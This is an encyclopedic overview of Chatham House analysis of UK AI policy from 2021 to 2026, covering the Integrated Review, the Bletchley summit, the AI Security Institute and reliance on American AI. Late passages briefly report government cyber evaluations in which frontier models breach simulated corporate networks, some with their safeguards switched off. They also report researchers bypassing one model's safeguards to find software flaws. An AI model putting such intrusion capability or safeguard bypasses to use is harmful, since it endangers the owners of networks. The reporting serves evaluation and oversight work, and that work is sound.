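# Chatham House on AI in UK foreign and technology policy

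## Chatham House and the "science and tech superpower" ambition, 2021–2023

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a London policy institute that has studied international affairs since 1920. Since 2021 its authors have asked what a country of Britain's size can do about artificial intelligence when the United States and China are far ahead. The question grew out of a broader one about the UK's ambitions in science and technology. In March 2021 Boris Johnson's government published the Integrated Review, its strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy, which said the UK would be a "science and tech superpower" by 2030.

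Chatham House is a charity funded by members' subscriptions, donations, larger philanthropic gifts, bequests, and support from companies and "strategic partners", according to its *Annual review 2022/23* (2023). The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office also funds some of its research, on cross-border conflicts, so the institute receives some money from the government whose policy it assesses.

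Chatham House has no institutional view, although people often quote its papers as if it did. Its research papers, including Robin Niblett's *Global Britain in a divided world* (2022), carry a notice that the institute "does not express opinions of its own" and that the authors are responsible for what they write. Niblett's papers still have unusual weight because he was the institute's director from 2007 to 2022. His 2022 paper also launched a project called UK in the World, which his successor, Bronwen Maddox, made a permanent programme. Olivia O'Sullivan has led the programme since May 2023. A separate Digital Society Programme works on technology and its governance.

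### What the government meant by a superpower

*Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, the UK government's 2021 Integrated Review, said that in 2030 Britain should still be "at least third in the world" on relevant measures of scientific research and innovation, and should have a leading edge in critical areas such as AI.

The first test, remaining third on relevant measures, would be hard to fail. Ministers did not say which measures were relevant, and in the same document they placed Britain second for Nobel prizes, third for technology companies worth over $1 billion and fourth in the Global Innovation Index. Remaining third is also an odd goal for a country on its way to becoming a superpower, since it requires no rise in rank. Ministers also used the word "superpower" inconsistently. In a graphic near the front, they listed "a science and technology superpower" among the things Britain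 already was. Later they called the country "already an S&T power" and used "superpowers", in inverted commas, for the countries with a lead to defend.

The more useful idea was a way of choosing. A mid-sized country cannot lead in everything, so for each important technology the government would pick one of three approaches:

- **Own:** Britain leads and owns new developments, from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale.
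- **Collaborate:** Britain has something unique to contribute, which makes it a partner in work it shares with others.
- **Access:** Britain acquires the technology from elsewhere, through options, deals and relationships.

Ministers would build up British capability where the benefits were greatest and where Britain either could realistically lead or faced too much risk from relying on "non-allied sources of supply". Dependence on an ally did not count as a danger, so these criteria would have allowed the reliance on American AI that came to worry Chatham House writers in 2025 and 2026.

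AI was one of three case studies, alongside quantum computing and engineering biology. The UK government said Britain had "an early lead" thanks to home-grown research, start-ups and a history of innovation in computing. It pointed to a partnership with industry and academia worth nearly £1 billion and said it was reviewing the country's AI needs for the next decade. It did not say whether AI was a technology to own, share or buy.

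The ambition had a real basis. Britain attracted more venture capital than Germany, France and Sweden combined, and Oxford University and AstraZeneca had just produced a COVID-19 vaccine. Ministers promised at least £800 million for a new agency for high-risk research, at least £6.6 billion for defence research over four years, and easier visas for scientists. They also committed to raising total public and private spending on research and development to 2.4% of GDP by 2027.

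That last figure is a modest target for a "superpower". The Conservative Party adopted it in its 2017 manifesto because it was then the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Meeting it would only have brought Britain up to that average.

Ministers themselves admitted the other weakness. They wrote that support for early research "often falls away" before a company can bring an idea to market, so innovation and intellectual property sometimes leave the country before the company has matured. The best-known British case is an AI company, DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. By the government's own definition, Britain does not "own" what DeepMind makes, however many of its researchers work in London. Seven months after the Review appeared, Peter Rochelle published "Less rhetoric, more action", an essay on its science and technology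 ambitions, in *The Integrated Review in Context* (2021), a collection from the Centre for Defence Studies at King's College London.

### A broker instead of a great power

Two months before the Review came out, Niblett (2021) argued in *Global Britain, global broker* that Britain should use its seats in international bodies, its diplomats, its aid and its armed forces to broker solutions to shared problems, rather than try to become "a miniature great power". This modest aim reflects the economic projections he used. In 2030 Britain would still have the world's sixth-largest economy, at about $4.6 trillion, but the American economy would be seven times as large and the Chinese eight times, leaving Britain at the top of a second tier.

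Niblett named six goals: protecting liberal democracy, peace and security, climate change, global health, fair taxation and growth, and the defence of cyberspace. AI was not among them, and he did not mention it in his summary of the paper. The technology topics in the summary were cybersecurity, disinformation and the taxation of digital companies. He noted that a country's influence depends partly on technological innovation, but left most such intangible factors outside the paper's scope. Soon afterwards, the government put science and technology at the centre of its strategy.

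Niblett also ranked the EU and its members as Britain's most important partners, followed by the US. He put the EU first because he expected it and its members to be the most closely aligned with Britain across all six goals. He also gave priority to Asia-Pacific democracies such as Australia, Japan and South Korea, but he placed India among the countries that would be rivals or, at best, "awkward counterparts" on many of the goals.

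Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London, had a different geographical focus. Its paper *The Integrated Review* called the Review's "tilt" to the Indo-Pacific the most conspicuous grand-strategic decision by a British government in decades. The paper quoted the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which had seen "two distinct visions" of Britain's role in the debate before the Review and had taken Chatham House to represent one of them. Both camps wanted Britain to share burdens and help write international rules, but they differed on where it should do so. Niblett started from Europe and the institutions Britain already belonged to, while Policy Exchange wanted the country to help create a new order rather than preserve the one that followed the Second World War.

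Chatham House's first comments on the finished Review focused on this dispute about geography. Whitman (2021), in *UK's vision is confident, but success is a long way off*, wrote on the day the Review was published that the government's ambitions for its relations with the EU were "notably thin" and that its diplomatic plans needed far more money. He mentioned technology only in the context of military research and did not mention AI. A week later, Chatham House's *Global Britain lays out its stall, but EU missing in action* (2021) judged the tilt modest, since seven of the nine priority actions for the Indo-Pacific concerned general cooperation or trade. It described the passages on building a science and technology power as the most thorough in the Review, but only in one sentence, which did not examine the measures or spending behind them or mention AI.

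### The test of March 2022

A year later, Niblett assessed the government against the Review's four objectives. He gave it credit on the first two, upholding a liberal democratic order and contributing to international security. He called its record mixed on the third, resilience to climate change, disease and poverty, because ministers had cut foreign aid severely and suddenly. He described the fourth, the national economic agenda that included the superpower aim, as "very much a work in progress".

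Much of his chapter on that agenda is about trade, where Britain was doing poorly. The EU had taken 42% of British exports in 2020, and Britain had then left its single market. By early 2022, the volume of British goods exports was still more than 10% below its pre-pandemic level, while those of advanced economies as a whole were 5% above theirs. The government had responded with trade deals further afield and lighter rules for new industries such as financial technology, biotechnology and AI.

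The chapter has two paragraphs on AI. The government had published an AI strategy in September 2021, had put more than £2.3 billion into the field since 2014, and wanted to keep regulation "to a minimum". It was even open to weakening or scrapping a rule dating from EU membership that prohibits algorithmic decisions without human oversight. Niblett wrote that, from the government's perspective, the approach appeared to be working. Britain ranked third in the world for venture capital, after the US and China, and was well ahead of the rest of Europe in start-ups. Its investment in "deep tech", a category that includes AI and robotics, was growing faster than any other country's.

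Those figures do not support that conclusion. They come from Tech Nation, a start-up network that the government then helped to fund, and the charts stop at 2020, when Britain was still applying the EU's single-market rules and had no AI strategy. They are good evidence that investors liked Britain, but they provide no evidence that the new regulatory freedom was a reason.

His stock market figures are better evidence of whether start-ups grow into large companies. Wise, a money-transfer firm, listed in London in 2021 at $11 billion, the exchange's most valuable technology listing ever. But London hosted only 5% of the world's initial public offerings between 2015 and 2020, and its share of global equity values fell from 8.5% in 2005 to 3.6% in 2020. This is a later stage of the commercialisation problem that the government itself complains about. A British technology company that outgrows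 its venture capitalists has good reason to consider listing in New York.

Niblett argued that Britain can act alone in industries where it already has scale, such as finance, but does better inside a group in industries that need a lot of capital and a larger home market. He applied this distinction to space, for which he recommended the European Space Agency and close work with the EU. It also fits AI well, because training the most capable models has since become an industry of the second kind.

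Meanwhile, Britain's scientific ties with Europe were weakening. In the Review, ministers had expected Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to keep British and European researchers working together. A year later, Niblett reported that British scientists were excluded from its projects, although the UK and the EU had negotiated their inclusion. Britain did not rejoin until January 2024.

### Who would write the rules

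The most important part of the 2022 paper for AI is its warning about Washington and Brussels. In the Review, the government had promised to be "at the forefront of global regulation on technology". But in the autumn of 2021, American and EU officials began meeting in a new Trade and Technology Council that did not include Britain. They planned to seek agreement on data security, export controls, digital trade, the governance of large technology companies, and standards for technologies such as facial recognition.

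Niblett argued that Britain had less bargaining power than the EU in digital technology. The EU is a huge market and the most active regulator of American technology companies, so the US has to deal with it as an equal. Britain's allies listen to it on defence because they need its contributions, but it had nothing comparable to offer in digital technology and risked becoming "more of a rule-taker" in the short term. Something similar had already happened with steel. In October 2021 the US eased its Trump-era tariffs on EU steel but not on British steel, and the relief that Britain finished negotiating in late March 2022 followed a framework designed by the US and EU.

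He considered three ways out. Britain could try to join the council, and the Americans might welcome a regulator more liberal than the EU, but he thought this would be very difficult. It could deal with each side case by case, but it risked being isolated if Donald Trump returned to the White House or someone like him was elected. He preferred a "G7 Plus", made up of the G7 and Indo-Pacific partners such as Australia and South Korea, where Britain would be less alone and have more influence. This moved him somewhat closer to Policy Exchange, because the Indo-Pacific now mattered to his plan too, as a hedge against both Washington and Brussels.

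Niblett said that Britain had DeepMind and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, but was "not an AI superpower" able to set rules for others as the US and China might. He said it could still broker compromises on AI standards between the Americans and the Europeans. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI, had warned that Britain must spell out its own approach to regulation soon or end up adopting the EU's. Niblett added that ministers had to choose between undercutting other countries' rules to drive innovation and trying to lead the writing of AI standards that fit the values of liberal democracies.

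The common US–EU rulebook for AI that Niblett feared did not emerge from the council, which held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024. The other danger he had listed, Trump's return to office, came about in January 2025. His estimate of Britain's weight did not depend on the council, and it is the part of his argument that has lasted.

### The Refresh of March 2023

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led Rishi Sunak's government to update the strategy after only two years. The *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, published in March, kept the superpower aim but narrowed it to five priority technologies: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, engineering biology and future telecommunications. The original strategy had mentioned AI as an example of a critical area. Sunak had created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February, and an International Technology Strategy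 followed later in March.

In *UK is too tight on the money and too vague on China*, which Chatham House published on the day of the Refresh, Lawrence (2023) called the Refresh more coherent than the 2021 Integrated Review but criticised its funding. The government had found an extra £5 billion for defence, when the defence secretary wanted £11 billion. Support for Ukraine would use £2 billion of that and nuclear submarines another £3 billion, leaving almost nothing for anything else. Lawrence wrote that Britain "does not have the resources for the role in the world it would like" and would do better to accept that it was now a middling power, albeit one with nuclear submarines. The same argument could apply to the "science and tech superpower" ambition, which Lawrence did not mention.

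OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day. Others at Chatham House were already writing about AI. Its publications between September 2022 and April 2023 included work on AI and refugee protection, AI governance and human rights, and common assumptions about the technology. Chatham House filed all of this under human rights, separately from its work on Britain's place in the world. It brought the two subjects together after October 2023, when the government announced its AI Safety Institute.

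## The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024, and what followed

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first high-level political meeting about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models of the day. Sunak invited China as well as the United States, along with AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a legally non-binding promise to identify the risks of frontier AI together and build a shared scientific understanding of them.

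A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute. It took over the researchers of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which his government had started in April with £100 million. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test models, carry out safety research and share its findings with companies, the public and other governments. Early tests would cover four areas: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, how it might affect society, for example through bias or manipulation, whether its safeguards held, and whether people could lose control of it.

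Ministers gave the institute very little power. It was "not a regulator", would not designate any model as safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models depended on promises from the companies. But ministers did see one advantage over private testers, writing that only governments can test for national security risks because the work requires "very sensitive knowledge".

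Chatham House made its first contribution before the summit, in an article for its magazine. *AI Safety Summit* (O'Sullivan 2023) urged Britain to use the meeting to take on a problem-solving role in the global effort to govern AI. That role is close to the "broker" role Robin Niblett recommended in 2021, and far from that of a "science and tech superpower".

### A "London effect"

On the day of Sunak's announcement, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) said the summit would not produce a new international regulatory framework. It said the summit would still be worthwhile if governments left with a shared understanding of the major risks and ways to fill gaps in their own knowledge, and if it began a process that gave a prominent voice to the Global South and other states with little AI capacity.

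The expert comment gave several reasons for expecting no more. AI was advancing faster than experts had predicted, the US and China were competing to build it, and the international institutions founded after 1945 were struggling even with older problems. Private companies were doing most of the development, unlike with nuclear power, space or telecommunications, so any rules would have to bind them and draw on their knowledge. Some critics doubted the warnings about frontier AI altogether and thought they distracted from job losses and discrimination. Chatham House did not try to settle that dispute, and presented the case for bringing governments and companies together as one that people on either side could accept.

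It then considered whether Britain could have a "London effect" on AI governance, a phrase that plays on the "Brussels effect" and the "Beijing effect". The Brussels effect is the tendency of technology companies to follow the EU's strict rules everywhere because they want access to its market. The Beijing effect describes China's sales of cheap digital infrastructure, often to developing countries, which arguably tie the buyers to Chinese habits of surveillance and data protection. Britain had neither source of influence, so a London effect would depend, at least at first, on its power to convene others and set an example.

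Britain's AI Safety Institute proved easy to copy. By May 2024 the US, Japan and Singapore had safety institutes of their own, and South Korea, Canada, France and India followed. The summits also continued without Britain in charge. Chatham House had suggested that an offer from a similar AI power to host the next one would be a good sign, and South Korea hosted it in May 2024, followed by France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. But the summits did not keep their original focus on safety. Only the first had "safety" in its name, while the French called theirs an "Action" summit and the Indians an "Impact" summit.

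### Bodies that AI governance might copy

Chatham House compared four existing international bodies that people had proposed as models.

| Body | What it does | How it might carry over to AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses the state of research for governments | Experts advise governments on the pace of AI and the scale of the risks | Slow, and its findings bind nobody |
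| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Monitors access to nuclear materials | Inspectors track what developers need to build powerful AI | Already under strain; AI's inputs are less specialised than nuclear materials |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Checks the rules that states enforce against international standards | A small group agrees minimum standards and restricts AI trade with everyone else | Needs agreed standards, and leaves out countries that do not join |
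| UN Open-Ended Working Group | Holds regular talks on information technology and cybersecurity | Governments learn the subject and take public positions on responsible behaviour | Cannot enforce anything |

The comment makes the criticisms of the first two bodies directly. The criticisms of the other two follow from its general point that every regime must trade inclusiveness against speed, and broad support against the power to enforce rules.

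The models also differ in how much cooperation they require from the US and China. A nuclear-style agency needs powerful states to accept inspection. An aviation-style club has little force unless the main exporters of AI belong to it, and Britain is not a main exporter. But Britain could commission a scientific assessment on its own and invite others to join, so it is unsurprising that Chatham House suggested the new institute might act as a "precursor" to an independent, international body of experts similar to the climate panel.

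Eight months later, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) added proposals for governments to build AI as well as oversee it. Elliot Jones examined a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory. Countries would pool money and computing power on a scale few could afford alone, and would draw some talent away from private laboratories. Brandon Jackson proposed a publicly owned British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC, with a charter to protect its independence. In a foreword, Bronwen Maddox recalled an awkward scene from the time of the Bletchley summit, when Sunak, the elected leader of a G7 country, interviewed the businessman Elon Musk on stage and looked to him for answers.

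### Advice for the next government

O'Sullivan and Maddox (2024) wrote *Three foreign policy priorities for the next UK government* for the winner of the election due that year. They called their approach "realistic ambition" and argued that the UK should manage its relations with the US and China, repair those with Europe, and strengthen its role in global governance and development. The paper is more than fifty pages long and discusses AI mainly under the third priority, in two paragraphs.

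They called Bletchley a diplomatic win, though they admitted that it had attracted fewer world leaders than planned and that large technology companies had arguably dominated it. They thought it was an achievement to get the US and China to sign shared language about a technology they were competing to develop. They advised the next government not to treat the summit as one prime minister's event, but to keep mediating between the US, China, the EU and the big AI companies, and to work out how to include those companies in international talks. This advice repeated the October 2023 argument in nearly the same words. They added that Britain still had to work out its own approach to regulation, which is awkward for a country that hopes to mediate between the approaches of others.

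Most of the spending that O'Sullivan and Maddox proposed was outside AI. They wanted defence spending of at least 3% of GDP and, ideally, an aid budget of 0.7% of national income, but warned that the next government would have very little to spend. On science, they noted that Britain invested less than South Korea or Israel and could not match US or EU subsidies. They recommended targeted investment where British research was already strong, and mentioned the huge computing power that advances in AI require. They did not estimate the cost of AI diplomacy, but the £100 million behind the institute's predecessor gives some idea of it. This was a cheap way to gain influence by the standards of foreign policy, as it was only slightly more than the £90 million that they say Britain cut from conflict prevention in the Middle East and North Africa.

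Two weeks after Labour won the election on 4 July, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that scientists can make more diplomatic progress on AI safety than states can. It said states will never fully agree on what "safety" means because their definitions reflect their politics. China's, for instance, refers explicitly to sovereignty and social stability. Scientists, it argued, work from evidence and are comfortable admitting uncertainty. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers had met in Beijing to discuss "red lines" for AI, even though their governments remained rivals.

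The comment also warned that politicians can co-opt or reframe "independent" expertise and that some scientists have political biases of their own. It therefore called on the new network of safety institutes to protect the independence and funding of scientific exchanges.

### How much of a climate panel Britain got

The International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley agreed to produce, is the nearest thing to an IPCC for AI. The UK government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, to chair it, and placed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute. Like the climate panel, Bengio's group summarises existing research and does not recommend policies. It published an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024, only six months after Bletchley, and a full report in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed to the full report, with advice from representatives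 of thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

Bengio's report meets most of the criteria that Chatham House set in 2023, since it is international and led by experts. Its independence is less secure, because it began as a British commission and relies on a British secretariat. By contrast, governments jointly own the IPCC through the UN and approve its summaries line by line. The UN has since created its own scientific panel on AI, which is closer to the IPCC in form.

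The institutes also formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. Kenya is the only developing country in the network, which is a poor result for anyone who hoped it would give a voice to states without AI capacity. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate it.

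Its work since then has been technical. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members marked the completion of their first joint guidance at a meeting in Seoul that year. The guidance covers how outside testers can choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. Such guidance is useful and may be the most realistic form of a London effect, because countries can adopt a testing method without agreeing on what to do about the results.

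### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, Britain and the US had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. It also promised cooperation with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

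Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The founding paper only partly supports these claims. Three of its four testing areas fit the new name well enough, but the other, effects on society, explicitly included biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy.

Critics saw a broader retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety'" and towards national security. Rachovitsa made the case most fully in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, published in November 2025. She credited Britain with the summits, the scientific report and the idea of a national safety institute, but argued that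 it had then aligned itself with the Trump administration's priorities and helped to erase the vocabulary of AI safety. She reported that the network had rejected an American and British proposal to change its name. The network dropped "safety" from its name a month later.

Rachovitsa goes too far when she writes that the institute now focuses only on security risks. She defines AI security as the protection of AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors, but Kyle was using the word in its much broader national security sense. He told Parliament on 24 February 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control was still part of the institute's work (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Her argument about the neglected risks is stronger. If the best-funded institute in the world stops studying discrimination,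 governments will have less evidence about it and will find it easier to dismiss as speculative. Chatham House had warned about this sort of political interference in July 2024.

### What the security work bought

The reply to the critics is that the institute's security work made it important. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, written in the week Andy Burnham became prime minister, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argued that the institute anchored British influence on AI governance. Their best evidence is that in spring 2026 it was the only body outside the US with early access to Mythos, a family of models that the American company Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. They argue that such access supports national security and economic growth as well as bringing prestige.

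In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four leading developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the early access it had requested. By 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, an American think tank. AISI had also found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before release.

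The change of name does not explain all of this. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that its success came from early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Britain had most of those by 2024. The AI Security Institute (2024) reported that the technology department had one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and that the institute had over 30 technical researchers within a year. Governments do, however, have secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that AI companies lack. This supports the reply, because it gives companies their own reason to cooperate on those subjects, while they have no comparable reason to ask a government about bias.

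The institute's 2026 tests were of interest mainly for what they showed about AI models' hacking ability. In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. The researchers cautioned that neither network had active defenders, so they could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. A month later, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version had completed both simulations.

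The institute then built a harder test, called Zero Energy, around a corporate network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberate way in. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026). With its safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The network again had no active defenders, and a set-up error had given the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

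These results show that AI is advancing too quickly for the annual reports of the climate-panel model, a problem Chatham House noticed in 2023 but could not have measured then. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the latest models had exceeded even the faster trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, abilities grow nearly sixfold between annual reports. Governments need test results within days of a model's arrival, and the institute published its Mythos findings within a week.

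Britain's AI Safety Institute is closer to a nuclear inspectorate than to a climate panel, but it has no treaty behind it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing means little unless the law lets someone demand access to a model and block its release. Britain has still not given the AI Safety Institute the power to impose decisions on companies, so for now it can inspect only what American companies choose to show it. The government hopes to use the institute's standing to win an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, in 2027.

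## Dependence on American AI and the case for shared sovereignty, 2025–2026

Britain depends on American AI companies for permission to test their models and for most of the advanced AI it uses. Foreign companies control most of the servers in Britain that run this AI. This dependence was not Chatham House's main concern in the summer of 2025. Its *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) described a contest between Britain and other "middle powers", countries with real strengths in AI that cannot match the United States or China.

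The July comment responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the government's adviser Matt Clifford that Keir Starmer's ministers had accepted. Ministers wanted to invest in every part of AI, but Chatham House doubted that they had the money and advised them to focus on talent. British universities produce many AI researchers, who often stay in the country where they took their degree. Britain also had the English language, lighter regulation than the EU, and a chance to recruit researchers unsettled by Donald Trump's quarrels with American universities.

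The main obstacle to growing more companies in Britain was capital. Investors there were cautious, women made up only 14% of individual "angel" investors, and universities often demanded large stakes in companies their students founded. Chatham House wanted ministers to fix these problems.

This advice about recruitment was sensible, but it barely addressed who would control the results. It counted Google DeepMind's presence in London as a British strength, although the company is American-owned. Two months earlier, another Chatham House publication, *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025), had warned that Washington was pressing other countries to choose between American and Chinese technology.

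### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the US signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes it as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common AI standards and exports of AI models and data centres. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. Chatham House later gave a figure of £150 billion for the deal, but that was the total for the whole state visit across all industries.

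At a Chatham House event two weeks later, Simon Biggs, a researcher at Anthropic, said he suspected that Britain needed much more electricity and "compute", the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, thought domestic data centres would help the economy but make little difference to how powerful a British laboratory's models could be. Developers already train models in whichever country suits them. Her point holds only while foreign governments let them do so, as the Integrated Review had assumed allied governments would.

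In December 2025 the US reportedly suspended the deal, partly because of Britain's digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies. Talks restarted in February, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites. By late October the two governments had still not settled their disputes over the tax and online safety rules, and she called the revival "partial".

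### Four routes to sovereign AI

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, February 2026) is Chatham House's fullest treatment of the problem. It defines "sovereign AI" as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. A country can meet this definition while using foreign technology. Varela Sandoval and colleagues conclude that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the US and China, so any country would have to use some.

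Private investment in AI in 2024 came to $109.1 billion in the US and $4.5 billion in the UK, according to Varela Sandoval and colleagues. They think energy may be the best source of leverage for middle powers, since an energy shortage could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the US. This puts Britain at a disadvantage because its industrial electricity is expensive.

They recommend four approaches, each with its own risk.

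| Approach | What the country does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the AI supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | It backs the wrong niche, or a foreign company buys the winner |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access and investment | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data centre project | The superpower changes its priorities |
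| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries | The EU | Members are slow to agree and may still depend on American cloud companies |
| Hedge | Mixes suppliers from several countries and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan | The mixture is costly to run, and every supplier's government may distrust it |

Britain has tried a mix of approaches. It specialises to some extent in research and in testing frontier AI, although Google owns its best specialist, DeepMind. The Action Plan promised domestic infrastructure, international partnerships and incentives for AI companies to move to Britain.

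In practice, Britain has aligned itself with the US. This is a reasonable choice for a country that faces serious threats and has close military ties to a superpower. But an aligned country should get written terms on what access it will have and when its partner may suspend that access. Unlike the Emirates, which could bargain with capital, energy and a useful location, Britain had an informal memorandum that the US could put aside when it wanted concessions on tax.

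### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use model with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defence partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

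The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

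OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out during the same weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered it only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented this as voluntary, but the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had lifted the limits.

The effect of these episodes on Britain is easy to exaggerate, because ordinary Americans also lost Fable 5 and most of them had to wait for GPT-5.6. The US government favoured Americans most clearly with Mythos 5. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use the model again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

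The order was more important as a precedent, because it showed that the US government could withdraw a model from every foreigner within hours, and would do so on weak evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release but lost access anyway, according to Coleman and Lawrence in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*.

### The advice of 13 July

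Starmer resigned as prime minister on 22 June, and Andy Burnham was his likely successor. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) appeared on 13 July, after both American limits had ended and a week before Burnham took office. Chatham House argued that a strategy based only on closeness to the US "looks less sensible with every passing day". Its three priorities for the government were to build leverage, lead at home, and pool technology with allies.

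In its advice on leverage, Chatham House first argued that Britain's gains from cheap AI will depend less on which models it can get than on whether it has the energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories to turn AI's work into output. It recommended that the government find and remove obstacles in life sciences, advanced manufacturing and clean energy, which the 2025 Industrial Strategy already favoured. It also called for safe ways for AI developers to use NHS data. Fragmented systems and public distrust have kept developers from using these records, which could support a serious British programme in biomedical AI.

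Chatham House said that Britain should have enough computing capacity under its own control for "critical inference", meaning running the AI models on which essential services depend. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and joint projects with other middle powers. Chatham House advised against trying to out-build the US or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular.

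Chatham House did not say how much capacity this would take, but Britain is starting from very little. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports an estimate by Oxford researchers that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control over about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies operate most of the remaining capacity in Britain through a "control plane", the software that manages the servers. If these companies or their governments cut off access, machines in British data centres could become unusable.

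For Britain to lead at home, Chatham House wanted the government to revive digital identity, which Starmer's ministers had failed to relaunch and Burnham appeared to distrust. It called digital identity public infrastructure on which public services and new businesses could build. It also wanted more AI in public services, following work in Greater Manchester, where Burnham had been mayor, and told the government to build on AISI, which gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

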